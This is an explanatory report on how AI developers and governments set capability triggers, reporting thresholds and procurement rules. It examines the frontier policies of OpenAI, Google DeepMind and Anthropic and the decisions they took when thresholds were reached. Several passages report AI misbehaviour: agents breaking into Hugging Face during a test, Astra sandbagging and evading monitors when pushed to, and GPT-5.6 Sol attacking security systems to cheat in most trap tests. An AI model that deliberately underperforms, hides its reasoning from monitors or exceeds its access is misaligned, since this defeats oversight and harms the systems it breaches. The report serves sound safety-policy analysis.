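# Acting before an AI-enabled incident: evaluation triggers, reporting thresholds and procurement rules

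## What it takes to act before harm occurs

Evaluation triggers, reporting thresholds and procurement rules are policy tools for deciding, before an AI incident occurs, which signs of danger in an AI system oblige someone to act. An evaluation trigger is a test result, fixed in advance, that requires a named party to take a specified step, such as withholding a model until it has stronger safeguards. A reporting threshold is the level above which a developer must tell an authority about itself, its model or an event. A procurement rule is a condition that a buyer, usually a government, attaches to its purchases of AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines incidents to include events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property.

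Most of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about virology. Developers train a model by using computers to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a very large body of data. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers have often used training compute to define which models a rule covers, because a developer can calculate it before training ends, whereas finding out what a model can do requires testing it. Other legal definitions use financial measures, such as the developer's revenue, or tested capability.

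A known weakness of the compute threshold is that it counts only the computation used in training. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. The World Internet Conference's definition of the frontier is based on capability and includes no compute figure.

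A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field such as cyberattack or biological weapons. It may be a set of exam questions or an experiment in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. It measures an ability, which a model can have for months without anyone using it to do harm.

### The evidence dilemma

Rules fixed in advance address what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about the risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, some of it irreversible. Ordinary lawmaking makes this worse because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, and a major statute takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

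The dilemma remains even though the risks are no longer hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) restated it in November 2026, after models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The paper presents California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way to ease the dilemma, because it requires developers to disclose evidence that lawmakers can later use.

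Acting too late and acting too early do not always do equal harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is far worse than building test facilities too early, so security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. This is persuasive for test facilities, which cost little compared with a catastrophe. The argument is weaker for steps with larger downsides, such as keeping a finished model off the market, where a false alarm deprives people of real benefits. The same work says labour policy can wait for measured effects on wages and employment, because it assumes disruption would unfold over years. Work from the World Internet Conference similarly sorts risks by urgency and consequences, and calls for capability thresholds before deployment where harm could spread widely and be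 hard to reverse.

Requiring the burdensome step only if a model shows a dangerous capability avoids part of the dilemma. Some people expect that a model will soon be able to coach a novice through building a biological weapon, and others expect that none ever will. Both groups can agree to the same rule about what to do if one can, and the sceptics would expect the rule to require little more than testing.

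Another argument for published rules is that they help developers and governments coordinate. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on experimental games in which players must together contribute enough to avert a climate catastrophe. When players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, or what would happen if they crossed it, contributions collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Mengesha thinks AI developers and governments are in the same position, unsure where danger begins and what the others would do about it. A published rule does not reduce the uncertainty about where danger begins, but it lets each party know how the others intend to respond.

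Mengesha also warns that a badly set threshold can produce false alarms, which erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, or missed alarms, which let harm build up unseen. Firms also have a reason to resist written triggers, which limit the flexibility they may want when a competitor is close.

### Where if-then commitments came from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of conditional safety commitments for AI in 2023 with help from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first company policy followed as a pilot that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without mitigation. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep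 its risks below those thresholds.

Four months later, Karnofsky explained the idea for newcomers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), crediting the term "if-then commitments" to another paper. A developer commits that if a model has capability X, it will have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. In a December follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) discussed how to choose X, the "tripwire" capabilities. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies that broadly follow this form.

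Karnofsky regarded the first versions of the idea as prototypes, many of which might look ill-conceived after a year or two. He thought voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also thought the method did not suit every risk, and that where harm builds up through many small incidents, it might be better to notice problems and react to them.

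### The six parts of a rule

Relief agencies worked this way before AI companies did. In 2019 the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set up its first scheme for paying out before a disaster, in Somalia. Its scheme for floods in Bangladesh starts when forecasters expect the river to rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level at an upstream station, or 0.5 metres above it at a downstream one, and to keep rising (CERF, 2024). The upstream station reached the trigger on 4 July 2024. CERF allocated $6.2 million sixteen minutes after the alert, and four UN agencies used the money to provide cash and other help to 388,000 people.

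The fund could act that quickly because it and its partners had already agreed on the trigger, the activities and the money. ReliefWeb's *Guidance* (2025) on floods reproduces a definition of anticipatory action with the same three elements. The fund and its partners had also accepted some false alarms. In Chad, the first phase of CERF's drought scheme starts at a 42.5 per cent risk of below-average rainfall across a fifth of the target area, so the fund will sometimes pay out when no drought follows.

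A rule for AI needs six parts. Somebody has to observe a signal, and a threshold has to separate the signals that matter from the rest. A party must have a duty to act on it, and a recipient must get the information. The rule must also name a response, and a clock must limit how long each step may take. The three tools fill these parts differently:

| Part | Evaluation trigger | Reporting threshold | Procurement rule |
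|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Result of a capability evaluation | An event, or the size of a developer or model | Supplier's test results, documents and incident notices |
| Threshold | A capability level written down beforehand | A coverage threshold and an event threshold | Minimum terms for winning or keeping a contract |
| Party with a duty | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The supplier, and sometimes its own suppliers |
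| Recipient | The company's own decision-makers, sometimes a government body | A public authority | The purchasing agency |
| Response | Stronger safeguards, delayed release or a halt to development | The report itself | Refusal to buy, correction or suspension |
| Clock | The interval between tests, and the release date | The reporting clock | Dates in the contract |

A reporting rule's coverage threshold determines which developers or models it binds, usually by compute or revenue, and its event threshold determines which occurrences developers must report. The reporting clock is the time allowed for making the report, counted from a stated starting point such as discovery. A flow-down is a contract duty that the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers.

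Each tool has a weakness. Evaluation triggers are often tied to a serious response. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve company policies and for halting development in eight. But the company that runs the test commonly also judges the result. A reporting rule informs an outside recipient, who needs separate power to act on the report. A procurement rule includes a commercial penalty, but it affects only companies that want the contract. Mengesha proposes combining the tools by having developers, cloud providers and public agencies file their if-then plans in a public registry, with eligibility for government contracts as one possible reward for a good plan.

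Hydrologists can check a river level against past floods, but evaluators have no comparable record linking test scores to attacks, so the people who write evaluation triggers must set the thresholds largely by judgement.

### Signals before and after harm

Signals differ in how early they come. A test can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone has misused it. A near miss, an event that could foreseeably have caused an incident but did not, comes later, when a model is already acting on something, but still before any harm. Incident records come after harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news. The World Internet Conference counted about 2,700 records in it for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. Those totals depend on what journalists cover, and a regulator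 mostly learns from them about damage already done.

The same event can harm one organization and serve as a warning to everyone else, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

Earlier signals are less certain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* acknowledges that whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders depends on practical obstacles that a test leaves out. Some capability alarms will therefore not be followed by harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could also miss a dangerous capability. Near misses happen under real conditions and may expose problems that no test was designed to find. However, fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference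 assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The lead-time condition

Lead time is the time between a warning signal and the harm it warns of. An early signal is useful only if the lead time is longer than four delays added together:

lead time > detection + reporting + decision + countermeasure

The delay in responding to a model's capability starts on the day a test could first have found that capability. The detection delay lasts until somebody finds it, and the reporting delay lasts until a body able to act learns of it. That body then takes time to decide. The countermeasure delay ends only when a defence is working, for example when hospitals and power companies have repaired the software that the model can attack.

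In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer tests its models every 90 days. A model gains a dangerous capability just after a test, so nobody sees it for 90 days. The developer then takes 15 days to report it, the government 60 to decide what to do, and defenders 120 to deploy a defence, for a total of 285 days. If criminals can get an equally capable model after 200 days, the defence arrives 85 days late. On average, a capability would appear midway between tests, which reduces the total to 240 days, but a planner who wants to be safe has to use the longer figure.

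Lead time depends heavily on how fast a capability spreads. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The gap closes because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls steeply once one developer has reached it. Toner estimates that it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a good gaming chip. Outsiders may have less time than the full gap. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) counts the period from when a laboratory discloses the capability to a government, so any delay in disclosure leaves less time for defence. Toner does not extend the argument to harm from the model itself, where the lead time may be close to zero because a model can do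 damage while its developer is still testing it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a related condition, τ_AI < τ_response, where τ_AI is the typical interval between important capability changes reaching deployment and τ_response is the time needed to assess them and put an adequate response in place. In the illustrative case, the response takes 195 days even without the wait for a test, so a developer that deployed a major advance every six months would release the next one before defenders had dealt with the last. Safeguards may still be adequate when the inequality holds, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the model back, which adds lead time at least until a competitor catches up.

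Each tool shortens different delays. Evaluation triggers speed up detection through more frequent tests, and speed up decisions because the response is written in advance. Reporting thresholds shorten the reporting delay, and can also speed up detection when an event reveals something the tests missed. In the illustrative case, monthly tests would save 60 days, a three-day reporting deadline would save 12, and a response agreed beforehand would save perhaps 50. That leaves 163 days, of which the defence itself takes 120.

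Procurement rules can shorten those 120 days. A government can buy only from suppliers whose safeguards already work, and it can write a right to urgent fixes into the contract. This protects the government's own systems, but a private hospital outside the contract waits as long as before. For everyone else, the defensive work has to begin before the signal, as it did in Bangladesh. Toner's examples include preparing infrastructure operators for AI-driven attacks and stockpiling protective equipment against an outbreak. The Carnegie Endowment paper offers a cheaper option, a buffer that starts the response when tests show that a capability is near, though this causes more false alarms.

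## How a capability trigger is written and measured

A developer that wants warning before a model becomes dangerous has to decide six things in advance: which harm to guard against, which capability would enable it, which test to use as a proxy for that capability, what alert level to set below the danger level, when to test, and what response to commit to for a given result. Most companies describe the capability in words and leave their evaluators to set the scores. METR compared twelve company policies and called xAI and Magic unusual because they rely heavily on benchmark scores.

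### From a harm to a test

Writing a capability trigger starts with a threat model, a plausible route by which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common threat models in METR's comparison are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Writers also have to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are some way behind the best, suggests thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage as one possible threshold. Competitors do part of this work together. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes work with other laboratories, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to develop a shared understanding of cyber threats.

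The next step is to derive a capability from the threat model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. It calls the result a critical capability level.

Many such levels refer to uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker compared with what the attacker could have done without it, so they need a point of comparison. Google DeepMind compares with a world that has no generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the point of comparison matters because, if evaluators compared each model with its predecessor, a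 capability could grow from harmless to dangerous without any single model adding much.

Evaluators cannot test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so they use safe tasks that an attacker would also have to complete. Under METR's template, they look for a task that is a prerequisite of the dangerous capability, then try to show that the model cannot do it even when people work hard to make it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, may include training the model further on the task, connecting it to tools or running several copies as a team.

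A model that fails a test of a prerequisite skill very probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it, because a real attack requires more than the prerequisite. Evaluators therefore need harder tests as soon as models begin to pass.

### Setting the alert level

METR suggests that developers publish two scores for each dangerous capability. One is the developer's best estimate of how a model would score if it had the capability. The other is an early-warning score, low enough that the developer feels confident about any model below it. Google DeepMind uses a similar device, the "alert threshold", which it designs to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Neither organization gives a formula, but a simple one follows from the definitions:

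alert level = danger level − expected growth between tests − elicitation allowance

In this invented example, a score of 60 per cent on a set of hacking tasks marks the danger level. Models have been gaining 4 points a month and the developer tests every three months, so a model could gain 12 points before anyone tests it again. The evaluators think a determined attacker could get 8 more points out of the model than they did. The alert level is therefore 60 − 12 − 8 = 40 per cent.

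Testing every six months instead of every quarter raises the expected growth between tests to 24 points and lowers the alert level to 28. A developer that needs two months to build its safeguards should set the alert level another 8 points lower, at 32 with quarterly tests or 20 with half-yearly ones.

However, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because frequent testing had taken time its teams could have spent improving the tests. The same version of its policy also called for a new assessment whenever a model had four times the effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. METR's template has the same two conditions. A compute condition is useful for a company that trains its models in bursts, because a fixed date may fall just before a large gain.

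The elicitation allowance is harder to estimate. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques that attackers would use, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A developer can use the gap between an ordinary run and an intensive one as its allowance, but that is only a minimum, since outsiders may find a technique its staff never tried. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into automated AI research than it does itself, so for that capability it may also look at how far models have sped up its own work.

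A test score is only an estimate of a model's true success rate. If the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 40 per cent on 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/50) = 0.069, or about 7 points. If the alert level is 40 per cent, a developer would miss a model with a true success rate of exactly 40 per cent in about 45 per cent of such tests. To catch that model about 95 times in 100, the developer has to act on any score of 30 per cent (15 tasks) or more. This lower threshold causes more false alarms, because a model with a true rate of 25 per cent would also reach it about a quarter of the time.

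The error shrinks slowly as the test set grows, from 11 points with 20 tasks to 3.5 points with 200. Running the model many times on the same tasks averages out the random variation in its results on each one, but provides little information about tasks outside the set. If many tasks involve the same software, a model will tend to solve or fail them together, and the real error will be larger than the formula gives.

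Until October 2024, Anthropic had a fixed safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the dangerous level. Its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer, and it concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide a buffer should be. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of future growth from its evaluators. Anthropic was candid about why it removed the number, but outsiders can check an informal estimate less easily.

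### Why sudden jumps break the formula

The formula assumes that models improve steadily. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into practice systems to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, scored 76 per cent in November. On the invented scale above, the August model would be 13 points below the alert level and the November model 16 points above the danger level, so a developer testing every three months would have had no warning. If the developer had expected a 49-point rise in one quarter, the formula would have given an alert level of 3, which almost any model would exceed.

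This is partly because hacking involves long chains of steps. OpenAI linked the recent gains especially to models' ability to work for longer without a person. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the attack 35 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step it will complete 60 per cent of attacks, and at 99 per cent it will complete 90 per cent. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore take a model from below the alert level to the danger level.

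Capability gains also vary from one model to the next. In August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased system, Model 2, that was stronger than its Claude Mythos 5. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company considered it a noticeable improvement but a smaller one than the earlier Mythos Preview, which could find severe software flaws automatically. A growth rate averaged over several models would have underestimated the most important gain, the one from Mythos Preview.

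If progress outruns its safety buffer, Google DeepMind may test more often or change its alert thresholds. METR's template requires developers to argue in writing, before they scale up training, that the next model will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI went further in December 2025 and began planning as though every new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity, so test results no longer determine when it starts preparing.

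### Cyber thresholds at three companies

The exact wording of a trigger matters more now that companies use it to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) has built its framework for meeting California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice on parts of its existing safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. That policy has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

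OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the company's Critical level for cyber, which a model can reach in two ways. The first is being able, without human help, to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of those flaws. The second is being able to devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

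Google DeepMind has one critical level for cyber, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its current policy, effective July 2026. The policy's table covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. This is surprising because Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) stated in February that every member firm, including Anthropic, had published a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

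| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | High and Critical | One critical level | None |
| What it describes | At Critical, attacks that the model can carry out by itself | Added expected harm from attacks that the model assists | Not applicable |
| Warning below the threshold | No level below High | An alert threshold, with no score stated | No cyber alert level |
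| Required response | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | An assessment and response plan at the alert threshold; approved safeguards before external release at the critical level | None specific to cyber; Anthropic may still pause at its discretion |

OpenAI's Critical level is the easiest of these to test, because evaluators can watch a model build a working exploit. They still have to decide how many systems are "many" and what counts as hardened. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can observe expected harm. Evaluators have to estimate who would use the model, which targets they would attack and what defences they would face, and two competent teams could easily disagree.

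The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also calls the High level for cyber vague and questions its emphasis on automation, since a model could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work. The post says the Critical level sounds extremely high. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level.

Lower levels can give early notice even when they require little. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that they changed few decisions, because everyone had agreed that Medium-risk models were acceptable to release, but argues that they helped people see how far along the scale a model was. By contrast, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026 for significant risks that begin below a critical level. These cover biological and similar weapons and misalignment,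 but not cyber.

A risk scale also needs at least one tier that the model has not reached. The EU code requires signatories to include such a tier and to make their tiers measurable. Once Astra had passed the Critical level, OpenAI had no higher cyber level to watch for. By then the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

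The companies also differ in how firmly they commit to a response. When a model reaches an alert threshold at Google DeepMind, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may consist of updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the threshold triggered too early, but a company under commercial pressure could also change a threshold that was working well. Google DeepMind may also take rival models into account, and can conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk if a public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards.

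According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its firm promises to delay now apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or all its competitors have strong safety measures. Readers can therefore no longer work out what Anthropic will do from a capability result alone. The company argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

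### Where the measurements fail

ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, is a good example of a saturated test, one that the best models have almost or completely solved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on it. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, meaning that material about those flaws might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a web browser component, all made public more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

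A perfect score shows that a model has passed every level the test can measure, but not by how much. Replacing the test solves that problem, but a new test has no history, so evaluators cannot calculate monthly growth from it and have to estimate the danger level again. With only 20 tasks, the sampling error is also large. Anthropic said it abandoned fixed evaluations partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

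High scores can also be weak evidence of potential harm. ExploitBench tests models on known flaws, whereas OpenAI's Critical level concerns unknown ones. OpenAI therefore asked experts to test Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and the model found new flaws and combined them into working attacks. This is much better evidence, but it doesn't account for how quickly defenders would respond. Google DeepMind expects automated defence to limit the damage from stolen cyber-capable models, so it recommends less costly security for their weights than it otherwise might.

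The gap between test and harm is wider in biology. METR's template gives reference scores for ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory procedures. Human experts scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1 per cent, but answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out in a laboratory. Practical trials with novices come closer, and Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices for its 2025 assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such trials need volunteers, laboratories and time, so a developer cannot easily repeat them for every new version.

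Bengio and colleagues reported that models are getting better at telling a test from real use. This matters mainly because a model that recognizes a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. These results come largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can hide its ability but not that it does so unprompted. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

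The alert formula's allowance of 8 points may cover poor elicitation, but a model that deliberately underperforms could fall short of its true ability by any amount. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limits to its assessment of misalignment: models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and their relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. OpenAI gave its models nearly impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. Astra's result may well reflect better training, but it would have been the same if Astra had recognised the trap.

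Many evaluation schedules are tied to release, although a model can be in use inside the company long before that. Google DeepMind carries out its full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It runs lighter checks on versions that have finished a round of post-training, the stage after the main training run. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, its framework does not require deployment safeguards for internal use, because the company considers background checks and access controls enough to prevent misuse by its own staff.

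This reasoning applies only to dangers that come from malicious customers, not to those that come from the model itself. By August 2026 Anthropic's researchers were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased, and a test just before release would have come too late in that case. The testing interval in the alert formula therefore has to cover the whole period in which a company trains and uses a model internally.

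Companies have begun to check models earlier. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation, which looks at whether a model respects its limits, before internal use. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, and the company's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. None of these measures is a cyber capability test at a fixed point in training.

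### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

These problems have led developers towards a looser trigger, in which they act when they cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. METR's template requires a developer to adopt the safeguards or halt if it lacks reasonably strong evidence that the capability is absent. OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra. Based on a few days of tests and expert opinion, it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it tightened its security controls.

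The main argument for this approach is speed. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had definitely reached the Critical level until 1 September. A rule that required proof would have delayed the response by 25 days while the company kept developing the model under weaker controls. The looser trigger also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the model and gains most from releasing it. It allows for evidence that benchmarks don't capture, such as an expert's surprise at what a model did, and it still works after a test has saturated. Anthropic made a similar case in 2024 for replacing predefined tests with a positive argument that a model is safely below a threshold, writing that fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered far too early.

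The argument against a "cannot rule out" trigger is that the phrase has no fixed meaning until somebody decides how much doubt is acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A stricter company might have concluded from the same evidence that it could not rule the capability out. As models improve, evaluators will also be able to rule out fewer dangerous capabilities with confidence. The trigger may then stay on permanently, and people may stop treating it as a warning.

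Outsiders can check whether a published score of 40 reaches the alert level, but it is difficult for them to dispute a judgement that combines private tests with expert opinion unless they have access to both. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the company's latest policy as an improvement, but criticises it for still depending on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

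Combining the two kinds of trigger would remove much of the difficulty. A published alert score could automatically start a formal review, and the developer would then have to rule out the capability or apply the safeguards. Companies could not postpone the question, and the review would catch dangers that the test had missed, provided that evaluators could also start one without a high score. METR's template comes close to this, since developers publish early-warning scores, and a company committee and an outside organization make the final decision about what the developers can rule out. Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review, but they are compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Its policy requires a full review if its trustees ask for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reader would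 need to judge the risk.

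## What companies did when a trigger was reached

Companies have usually acted when one of their models reached a danger level, but they had not promised some of the most restrictive steps they took. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to a biological threshold with safeguards they had committed to in writing, and released the model. In 2026, Anthropic withheld one model, stopped some training and later paused new releases. None of these steps appears to have followed from a written trigger.

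### Two biological thresholds in 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until the spring of 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under the second level, ASL-2. A model needed the third, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. It also needed ASL-3 if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below that threshold.

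Claude Opus 4 met the second condition in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not determined whether the model's abilities required the higher level. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company preferred to err on the side of caution when it could not rule out the risk of helping a novice terrorist.

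In response, the company used classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block a narrow class of weapons information. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights, which are a large file.

Anthropic could act at once because it had prepared. In October 2024 it published a non-binding outline of the ASL-3 safeguards, and when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned that its next models might need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the safeguards in place before any model required them. They were running when Opus 4 launched, about three months after the warning. Anthropic also kept the right to remove them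 if later tests cleared the model, which made it easier to act on a suspicion.

OpenAI's first High classification for biology came two months later and followed a similar course. In February 2025, as METR records, OpenAI had found that its deep research tool, before safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, as High and released it with the additional safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

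In both cases the companies acted without being sure the trigger had been reached, as their rules allowed, and had the safeguards ready for the launch. The main downsides were the engineering work and some harmless requests blocked by mistake. Neither company had to keep the harder promise of holding a model back when the safeguards are not ready.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Early training results for Claude Mythos Preview suggested a large increase in general ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company worried that the model might damage Anthropic's infrastructure, so it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

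Over the following weeks the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by Anthropic, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws first.

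No written threshold required Anthropic to hold Mythos back from general release. The company's policy had no threshold for cyber, and a footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low for the dangers the policy did cover. It thought the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos to everyone. Someone who knew only the policy would probably have predicted a normal release.

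The improvised response suited the danger well because Anthropic expected other developers to have similar capabilities before long, which made a head start for defenders more useful than a simple delay. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. It then released Mythos's successor in two forms. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as the version for a small number of trusted partners, with those safeguards lifted. Fable 5 reached the public in June, about two months after the Mythos announcement.

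However, outsiders could not have known in advance that Anthropic would restrict access to the model, and once it did, they had no terms to hold it to. Anthropic could also still earn money from the model, because partners would pay after using the free usage it had committed, worth up to $100 million. The restriction applied to outside users, so it did not address risks during the 42 days when staff were already using the model.

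OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 was closer to the 2025 pattern because the company had a written cyber threshold and had promised a response.

| Decision | Signal | Written threshold | Response | Time | Promised in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Company could not rule out that Opus 4 would help novices make weapons | ASL-3 | Classifiers and stronger security at launch | About three months from first warning | Yes |
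| OpenAI, July 2025 | Company suspected that ChatGPT agent could help novices | High, biological and chemical | Additional safeguards at launch | About five months from first warning | Yes |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws by itself | None for cyber | Access for selected defenders only | 42 days from first internal use | No |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra | Critical, cyber | Tighter security during development | A few days from first tests | Yes |

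### Pauses later in 2026

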